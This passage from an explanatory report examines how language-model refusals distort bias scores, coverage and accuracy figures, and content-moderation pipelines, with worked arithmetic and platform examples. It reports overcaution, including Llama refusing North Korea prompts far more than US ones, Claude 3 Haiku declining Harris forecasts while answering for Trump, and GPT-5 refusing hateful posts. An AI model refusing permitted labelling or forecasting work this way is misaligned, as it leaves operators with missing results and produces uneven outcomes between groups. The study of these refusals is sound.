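The phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* flagged 57 replies, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.564. Multiplying 57 by the precision and dividing by the recall gives the correct total of 94. This correction works on new replies only if they resemble those in the sample. A detector tested on replies to dangerous biology questions may perform quite differently on rationales for news ratings.

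### The refusals that bias scores miss

Detection errors do more damage when they affect one group more than another. Kashif and colleagues show this in a November 2026 study comparing what three small open models wrote about Americans and North Koreans.

In the first of two datasets, the researchers asked the models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone or working alongside them. Each prompt gave the person's nationality and a current or past mental health condition. The models gave a number on a scale in one call and an explanation in another. They were describing their own reactions rather than rating a supplied text, but a request to rate a text and explain the rating can have the same two parts.

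Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 of 120 requests for an explanation (52.5%). It refused 43 of the 60 about North Koreans and 20 of the 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. The researchers checked only the explanations for refusals, so these figures don't show how often Llama also withheld the numerical rating.

The second dataset asked what someone should do in practical situations, such as allocating housing assistance, and the models answered in a single piece of text. Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The researchers' filter at first found only 38 of the 58, because the other 20 spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the filter searched for a straight one. Since all 20 missed refusals concerned North Koreans, the error lowered the apparent ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

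Researchers who measure bias often delete refusals before scoring the answers, because a refusal such as "I can't assist with that request" contains no opinion to score. In the first dataset, deleting them would leave 17 of Llama's explanations about North Koreans and 40 about Americans. Even if a perfect tool rated all 57 equally fair, the scores wouldn't show that Llama had refused requests about one group more than twice as often as requests about the other.

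Deleting refusals can also make a comparison between models uneven. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* removed refusals to avoid biasing its results. When the task was to improve users' posts, this removed 8.9% of the replies from gpt-oss-20b but less than 2% of those from each of the other models. The models refused posts with offensive content, so gpt-oss-20b's remaining posts were probably milder.

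Kashif and colleagues next scored the refusals along with the answers, using seven tools: two word lists, a classifier for toxic comments and four language models acting as judges. The table covers explanations from all three models and includes only the tools that could distinguish between the replies. It shows the measured bias in explanations about North Koreans relative to those about Americans, so a ratio above 1 means that the tool found more bias in the explanations about North Koreans.

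| Tool | Ratio without refusals | Ratio with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon, a list of biased words | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |
| HurtLex, a list of hurtful words | 0.79 | 1.18 |

Including the refusals made the models' treatment of North Koreans look less unequal on three of the four tools. To see why, suppose a judge finds bias in 10 of 20 answers about North Koreans and 10 of 40 about Americans. Those rates are 50% and 25%, a ratio of 2. If the model also refused 40 prompts about North Koreans and 20 about Americans, and the judge rates every refusal as unbiased, each group now has 10 biased replies out of 60. The ratio falls to 1, and the model appears to treat both groups equally.

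The HurtLex ratio moved in the other direction by accident. The software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the HurtLex list, so every refusal counted as hurtful. When the researchers removed that word, the ratio with refusals fell to 0.77.

The Llama judge identified 10 of the 154 refusals across both datasets as unequal service. But it read one reply at a time, so it could not determine which group the model refused more often. It made the same criticism of refusals about Americans. A more capable judge would have the same problem if it saw only one reply at a time.

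The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias scores for the answers. A newspaper could likewise report its ratings with separate refusal counts for left-wing and right-wing articles. Kashif and colleagues also suggest a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. In the first dataset, these made up 28 of the 160 answers about Americans but only 8 of the 137 about North Koreans, the reverse of the pattern for refusals.

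The study can't show how common such disparities are, because only one of the three models refused, all three were small, and the prompts were designed to bring out bias. The North Korean prompts may also have triggered caution about international sanctions rather than prejudice. The arithmetic still applies whenever a model refuses one group more than another.

### Coverage and accuracy

A report on a model's ratings needs at least three figures:

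- Coverage = usable ratings ÷ items sent
- Accuracy on answered items = correct ratings ÷ usable ratings
- Accuracy over all items = correct ratings ÷ items sent

The third figure equals the first multiplied by the second. On hateful posts, for example, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on the items it answered but less accurate across all items, because it refused so many.

Which accuracy figure to use depends on what happens to the items the model doesn't rate. If people will rate them, accuracy on answered items is the better measure. Accuracy over all items is better when the model has to rate every item, but it penalizes a sensible abstention as much as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses can score higher than one that abstains when it lacks the information.

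### A worked example with 1,000 posts

Suppose a platform asks a model to rate 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the platform's rules. The model refuses to rate 60 posts, including 40 of those that break the rules.

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated | 60 | 880 | 940 |
| Declined | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| All posts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 94%. The model catches 54 of the 60 violating posts that it rates, so its recall on answered posts is 90%. But the platform had 100 violating posts, so the model's recall on all violating posts is 54%.

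Accuracy stays high despite the problem because most posts are harmless. If the model rates all 880 harmless posts correctly, its accuracy is 99.4% on answered posts and still 93.4% over all posts, even though it misses almost half of the violations.

The refusals also distort any estimate of how common violations are. Suppose people check the 940 rated posts and find the 60 violating ones. Their estimate would be 60 ÷ 940, or 6.4%, while the true share is 10%.

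If nobody looks at the declined posts, the platform can only calculate a range. At one extreme, none of the 60 declined posts breaks the rules, and the share is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. At the other, all of them do, and the share is 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%. In general:

- Lowest possible share = known violations ÷ all posts
- Highest possible share = (known violations + declined posts) ÷ all posts

This range is always as wide as the share of posts the model declined, here 6 percentage points. The 6.4% figure lies inside the range but is no more likely than any other value in it unless the declined posts resemble the rated ones.

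Recall has an even wider range. The model caught 54 violating posts out of a total between 60 and 120, so its overall recall could be anywhere from 45% to 90%, and reporting only 90% would give just the best case.

People can find out how many of the declined posts break the rules by reading them. One person could read all 60 in this example, and a larger platform could check a random sample. If a platform had a million posts in the same proportions, the model would decline 60,000. If people read a random sample of 300 of these and found that 200 broke the rules, the estimated share of rule-breaking posts on the whole platform would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. Without the sample, the platform would know only that the share was between 6% and 12%.

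### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians call ratings *missing at random* if the chance of a refusal depends only on things the operator knows about each item, such as its language. Among items that are alike in those respects, the refused ones would have received the same mix of ratings as the others, so an analyst can correct for the gaps using the available information. Ratings are *missing not at random* if refusals among such items still depend on the missing rating itself, and correcting for these gaps requires further evidence.

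Suppose an archive has 500 English and 500 German articles, and a model rates 450 of the English ones and 250 of the German ones. It finds a conspiracy claim in 20% of the English articles it rates and 40% of the German ones. The share among all rated articles is 27%, but this gives too little weight to the German articles. If the chance of a missing rating depends only on language, the operator can give the two halves of the archive equal weight and get the correct figure of 30%.

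That correction fails in the example of the 1,000 posts if the violating and harmless posts look alike in everything else the platform knows about them. The model declined 40% of the violating posts and about 2% of the harmless ones, so its refusals depended on what the platform wanted to measure. Real refusals often depend both on what the operator already knows about a post and on what the operator wants to measure. Im and colleagues found that models refused to rewrite abusive posts about nationality, religion or politics more often than others. An operator could correct for a post's subject, but that wouldn't be enough to estimate how toxic the posts are, because the models also tended to refuse the more toxic ones.

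An operator can't tell from the completed ratings which kind of gap they have, because a table of the answers looks the same either way. They need outside evidence, and the best way to get it is usually to have a person read some of the refused items.

### The model that declined for Harris

Refusals can also determine which models a study includes. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analysed answers that Cen and other researchers had collected almost daily from about a dozen systems during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The prompt asked each system to predict what percentages of voters in an exit poll would have a favourable or unfavourable opinion of a candidate. Forecasting is a different task from rating or writing a text.

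Claude 3 Haiku gave usable predictions for Donald Trump, but for Kamala Harris it often declined to speculate about exit polls, saying it aimed to avoid "partisan predictions". That reason would apply equally to Trump, and the two prompts differed only in the candidate's name. Parikh and colleagues included the model in their results for Trump but not for Harris.

All the models that remained in the Harris results predicted that voters would like her more than the polls showed. Their median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average. Nobody knows whether Claude 3 Haiku would have made the same mistake. Parikh and colleagues warn that the models that answer may be the most willing to give confident numbers. If cautious models would also have given Harris lower figures, their predictions are missing not at random, and the remaining ones exaggerate how far models in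 general overestimated her support.

Reweighting can't fix this, because there is no usable Claude 3 Haiku prediction for Harris to give more weight to. The gap also makes comparisons between the candidates less reliable. Suppose two models predict 70% and 60% for Harris, and a third declines but would have predicted 44%. Harris's average is then 65% instead of 58%. If the third model does answer for Trump, the two candidates' averages come from different sets of models. Using only the models that answered for both candidates would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't recover the missing prediction.

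The researchers left out some models for refusing and others because the program couldn't convert their replies into percentages. They left GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro out of the results for both candidates. They suspect developers deliberately made their models cautious about elections, but a general rule of caution doesn't explain why one model treated the two candidates differently.

### Filling the gaps

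When a model refuses to rate some items, reporting the range of possible averages is more honest than filling in neutral scores or leaving those items out. Suppose a model scores 90 articles from 1 to 5, with an average of 2, and declines to score another 10. Filling the gaps with 3s gives an average of 2.1, and leaving them out gives 2.0. Both figures look exact, but the true average could be anything from 1.9, if all the missing scores are 1, to 2.3, if they are all 5. In this example, the range is narrow enough to be useful.

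Operators who run a model on their own computers can also see the probability it calculates for each possible next word before it writes one. Zahraei and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the permitted survey answers at the point where a model began a refusal. On sensitive questions, predictions calculated from these probabilities were slightly closer to the real survey results than the answers models gave openly, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

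The result suggests that some refusals withhold a rating the model could have given. But the researchers found that the prediction for an individual question could change when they reversed or renamed the answer options, so they use the method only for averages over many questions. If the method also works for rating texts, which they didn't test, an operator could use it to estimate how many refused articles contain a conspiracy claim, but not to decide whether a particular article does.

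## What refusals mean for automated content moderation

If a model refuses to rate a few articles, a newspaper can have an editor read them later. A social media platform has less time, because a post stays visible until a person or an automated system removes it.

### How platforms use language models

Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement during the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside review companies. In the company's early tests, the AI caught twice as much banned sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still play a key part in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, and staff remain in charge of writing the policies, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

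*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI already handled half of Meta's review tasks in June and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that the 90% target applies only to specific content formats. Meta had reportedly been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says the company told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Some critics inside Meta thought the rollout was too fast and said the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts.

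In its announcements, Meta doesn't say how often its models fail to return a rating. Using its own model should give it more control over this, because it can train the model to label posts that a chatbot ought to refuse to write. A platform that rents a general-purpose model gets it with the filters and training that the developer chose for all customers.

The effect of a refusal also depends on the model's job. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes an earlier use, in which language models removed posts from the human review queue when they were confident that nothing was wrong. If a model refuses in that job, the post stays in the queue and a person still reads it. MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reports a newer use, in which Meta has trained a model to detect ads that look harmless but covertly lead people to illegal material. If that model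 returned nothing for such an ad, a human reviewer might have no reason to look at it.

### Leave it up, take it down or ask a person

If a user posts "Who Runs the Country?" on a platform that bans unfounded conspiracy theories about the government, and the model refuses to rate it, the platform's software needs an instruction for what to do with the post. If nobody wrote one, the policy becomes whatever the software does by default with a missing rating.

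*Leaving the post up* takes little effort and is usually right, because most posts break no rules. But the posts that the model refuses most often would then go unmoderated. Users could also learn to exploit this. If a certain slur reliably caused refusals, they could keep a threat online by adding the slur to it.

*Taking the post down* prevents that trick, but it punishes people for posts the model never judged, including harmless ones like those GPT-5 refused to label.

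*Sending the post to a person* gets it a proper decision, at a price. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day and its model refuses 1% of them:

- 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 unrated posts
- 100,000 minutes ÷ 60 = about 1,667 hours, at one minute per post
- 1,667 hours ÷ 8 = about 208 eight-hour shifts, every day

If a model update doubled the refusal rate, the platform would need about 417 shifts the next day. With only 208 available, its backlog would grow by 100,000 posts a day.

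A refusal rate of 1% may be an overestimate for ordinary political text. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, gave nine models 34 labelling tasks from political science, such as identifying the topic or stance of a text. Only 95 of 147,825 replies (0.064%) were unusable for any reason, including formatting mistakes. At that rate, the platform would have about 6,400 unrated posts a day, or 13 shifts of work. However, Hilbig required the commercial models to answer in a fixed format, which may have turned some refusals into labels. Hateful posts can cause far more refusals, so a platform has to measure the rate on its own posts.

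Platforms can combine the three designs. For example, they could leave an unrated post up while few people are seeing it, and send it to a human reviewer if it starts to spread. This would save reviewers time on posts that almost nobody reads, though a threat can do harm even if only its target sees it.

### When refusals fall unevenly on political groups

Suppose each of two parties has supporters who together write a million posts a day, and 2% of each side's posts break the rules. Party A's supporters argue mostly about immigration and often quote insults, so the model refuses to rate 2% of their posts, compared with only 0.5% of the posts by Party B's supporters. For simplicity, assume it refuses harmless and rule-breaking posts equally often.

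| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrated posts | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave up: rule-breaking posts that stay online | 400 | 100 |
| Take down: harmless posts removed | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| Ask a person: hours of review, at one minute each | 333 | 83 |

If the platform leaves unrated posts up, more insults from Party A's supporters stay up, and the people they insult get less protection. If it takes them down, Party A's supporters lose four times as many harmless posts as Party B's. Human review treats the two sides most equally, but Party A's supporters have to wait for a decision more often. If the platform hides posts during the wait, a comment on tonight's debate may not appear until tomorrow.

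The model can therefore disadvantage either side without mislabelling any post. The Chinese model Doubao, which mostly refused to rate requests about organising people in China, is an extreme case. A platform that used a model like this and took down unrated posts would remove most local calls to organise. If the platform left unrated posts up, those calls would be nearly the only political posts to escape moderation.

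A platform often doesn't know its users' politics, so it can't always produce a table like this one. But it can compare refusal rates by language, country and subject, which would be enough to reveal a pattern like Doubao's.

### What a missing rationale costs

Even when the model does return a label, the platform may need a reason for it. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty covers demoting a post and suspending an account as well as removing a post, though there are exceptions, such as for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. Among other things, the statement has to include:

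- the restriction, and how long it lasts and where it applies, if relevant
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether automated tools made the decision or found the content
- the law or rule in question, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The law requires the platform's reasons rather than the model's, so a missing rationale doesn't automatically break the law. Software can fill in much of the statement from a label and a rule number, but explaining why a particular post breaks the rule is the hardest part to automate. If the platform removed "Who Runs the Country?", it might cite the claim that officials "quietly agreed" to lose the president's orders and explain that the article gives no evidence for it. Without a rationale from the model, someone has to read the article to write that explanation, or the platform has to ask a model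 again.

When a model refuses to rate a post, a platform that removes unrated posts has a bigger problem than one that leaves them up. It has to give a statement of reasons for the removal, but the true reason is that the software returned no answer, which doesn't show that the post broke a rule. Leaving the post up doesn't require a statement of reasons, though anyone who reported the post can complain about the decision.

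Appeals are also harder for users who know only which rule was applied, because they have to guess which sentence caused the removal before they can explain that it was a quotation or a joke. Under Article 20, larger platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and can't rely on automation alone. In practice, an appeal may still begin with software. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta's AI had deleted by mistake often found they could appeal only through more AI.

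Rationales also help auditors. An auditor who disagrees with 50 of 500 removals can calculate the error rate from the labels alone. If the rationales show that the model mistook quotations for the author's own words in 30 of those 50 cases, the auditor also has a likely cause to investigate.

Published statistics may not reveal refusals at all. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but doesn't mention refusals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced global figures for "enforcement precision", a measure of how many mistakes the company makes when it acts against content. If a model refuses to rate a post and the platform leaves it up as a result, the post would normally not count in a figure like this, because the platform took no action.

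### How explanations sway the people who check them

Human reviewers may see the model's label and rationale next to a post. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested how seeing a model's label and explanation affects people's judgement of political news. They asked 124 Americans to read three short news excerpts each and label them left, centre or right. Participants then saw a GPT model's label with an explanation, and could change their answer. Half got a one-sentence explanation, and the other half got three points.

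People who saw the one-sentence explanation changed 14 of 186 answers (7.5%), while those who saw the longer one changed 37 of 186 (19.9%), about three times the odds. Among answers that initially differed from the model's label, 15% changed to match it after the short explanation and 42% after the long one.

The explanations swayed participants whether or not the model's label matched the reference label, which came from ratings of the article's publisher. The share of participants' answers that matched the reference rose from 68% to 76% when the model's label matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when the model's label differed. Participants' confidence rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases.

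The experiment has no group that saw the label without an explanation, and none that just read the excerpt twice. A second look might have raised people's confidence by itself. Only 51 answers changed in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The participants were online workers rather than trained moderators, and the publisher ratings are a rough standard for judging single articles.

The researchers requested the short and long explanations separately, and the model labeled 8 of the 60 articles differently in the two requests. It called one article "right" when giving a short explanation and "center" when giving a long one, and explained both labels fluently. A reviewer who saw only one version would have had no sign that the label was unstable. A model that gives its label first can explain a wrong label just as fluently as a correct one.

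A platform could therefore have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. It could then measure how often the model's rationale changes reviewers' minds and check whether those changes are improvements. The rationale would still influence reviewers, as it did the participants in this study, who also answered first.

### Models built to return a label

A platform can avoid many refusals by using a moderation classifier. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score for each of its categories. Meta's Llama Guard labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the code of the violated category when text is unsafe. Neither needs to write a paragraph about the post, so there is little opportunity for a refusal.

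But a classifier with fixed categories may not cover what the platform wants to check. OpenAI's endpoint has no category for conspiracy theories, so it would probably give "Who Runs the Country?" low scores in every category. Those scores would mean that the article contains no threats or hatred, but a program could easily record them as a finding that it breaks no rules. gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this problem because the operator writes the policy. It takes more computing power than a small classifier, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

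Classifiers also disagree with one another. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints, four general-purpose models, and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. Most combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so any difference between two groups' scores came from the groups' names.

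These are the average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups, where 1 is the most hateful:

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

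Scores from different systems aren't fully comparable. OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag sentences that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above 0.629, so a score of 0.5 would count as hateful on one and acceptable on the other. Comparing two groups within one system avoids this problem. OpenAI's endpoint scored the same insults almost twice as high for Christians as for "woke people". Many hate speech policies protect religion but not political opinion, so this gap isn't necessarily an error, but it would produce the wrong results for a platform whose policy protects both.

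Some of the disagreement is harder to defend. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude gave between 0.855 and 0.998 when the slur was racial, and OpenAI's endpoint gave between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude seems to treat the slur as hateful in itself, while OpenAI's endpoint seems to give more weight to the rest of the sentence.

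Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so part of the variation may come from different ideas of what the term means, and a written policy might have reduced that variation. The sentences are also artificial, and the systems date from around 2024. Platforms rarely say which systems they use, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* quotes Fasching as saying it is "highly likely" that the large ones use or are considering tools like these.

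The study also found that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs or other insulting names for a group. The researchers give no count, but they warn readers to treat this model's results with caution. They describe no such problem with Mistral's moderation endpoint, so a platform that wanted to stay with the same company could have used that instead. It would have got a score for every post, but from the system that scored praise for a hate group as almost certainly hateful.

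### Remedies and the evidence for them

Writing a more precise policy is an obvious first step, but it may leave many of a model's errors uncorrected. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five collections of posts, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and rarely corrected those the models had been confident about. The models were just as confident when the researchers gave them a definition that didn't suit the task. A longer policy can also be less accurate than a short one. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the politics of full news articles, it was 62% accurate with brief definitions and 59% accurate with a long list of signs to look for.

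These results concern wrong labels, and nobody seems to have shown that a more precise policy also reliably reduces refusals. GPT-5 refused many hateful posts even though its prompt defined hate speech. As a quick check before any large job, Casanova and colleagues suggest asking the model to define the term in its own words and comparing its answer with the policy.

A "cannot determine" label lets the platform's software recognise doubtful posts and send them to a person. But it doesn't reduce the number of posts that people have to read, and it can't help when a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. A platform also has to track how often the label appears for each subject. If the model gives it to 1% of posts about sport and 20% of posts about immigration, it may be using the label to avoid immigration.

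Better evidence supports passing refused posts to a second model. In the test by Sun and colleagues, each of the other eight models labelled nearly all the posts that GPT-5 refused. But the second model may apply a different standard. For example, the first model might refuse to rate a post in which a user praises their own community with a slur that others use against it. What happens to the post could then depend on whether the second model resembles Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's endpoint. A platform can measure the difference by having both models label a sample of the posts that the first one accepts.

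Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce the differences between groups, but they didn't test this. If all the models share a bias, combining them won't remove it.

Human review is the only remedy here that doesn't rely on another model, but its main drawback besides cost is the burden on reviewers. One benefit the Oversight Board saw in Meta's plans was that AI could spare people from some of the most disturbing material. If a model refuses mainly graphic or hateful posts, those posts will fill the human queue. Moderators might then read fewer posts, but a much larger share of them would be disturbing. A second model could reduce this burden by handling the clearest cases.

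Tests before and after each update can catch a change in refusals before it affects many users. Hilbig advises researchers to try several models on 100 to 300 texts that people have already labelled, and to report the share of unusable replies along with accuracy. A sample of that size can reveal a large problem but is too small to measure rare refusals. If a model refuses 1% of posts, a test of 100 posts would contain no refusals about 37% of the time, and a test of 300 about 5% of the time.

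But counting refusals doesn't require human labels, so a platform can add thousands of old posts to the test at little cost. With 10,000 posts, a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 2% would mean about 200 refusals instead of 100, a difference far too large to be chance. The test should include many posts on the subjects that cause the most trouble, and the platform should run it regularly even when the developer hasn't announced a change.

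Running a downloaded model avoids surprise updates, because the platform decides when to replace it. In Hilbig's tests, this sacrificed little accuracy. The best commercial model for each task scored an average of only 0.015 higher on F1 than the best downloadable one, although the gap was about 0.05 on the most complex tasks.

In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), the Oversight Board asked for public comments on how platforms should send posts to human reviewers, handle appeals and audit their models. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will use what it learned in a report for the whole industry, which may give companies clearer guidance.

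### Refusals that may be right

Labelling text can do harm. A government could ask a model to read citizens' messages and mark anyone who seems to be organising a protest. It would need only a yes or no for each message, and the police could use the resulting list to make arrests. Refusing would protect people, even though each request looked like an ordinary labelling task. Doubao's refusals raise the same problem, since the labels it withheld would be useful to censors as well as researchers.

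A refusal is also easier to defend when the platform gives the model no rule for judging a post, or when the judgment depends on a fact the model can't check.

A platform must still decide what to do with a post when a model refuses to rate it. The post is already online or waiting to appear, and without a rating, the platform's default determines what happens to it. That default ignores the post's content, so it will often lead to a worse decision than a tentative rating from the model would.

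Refusing to label some posts is also a poor way to prevent misuse. A government that gets labels for 80% of its citizens' messages still has a dangerous list, but the same refusal rate leaves a moderator with no labels for a fifth of hateful posts, which is a serious gap. A developer that objects to a customer's purpose can refuse the whole job or close the account, which protects people better than scattered refusals and doesn't leave legitimate moderators with missing labels.

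A developer may not know the customer's purpose, which weakens this reply. A government agency can describe a surveillance project as content moderation, and anyone can run a downloaded model without an account. In such cases, the model's refusal may be the only safeguard left. The request itself sometimes reveals the purpose, because a moderator seldom needs the author's name, address and political loyalties to decide whether a post breaks a rule.
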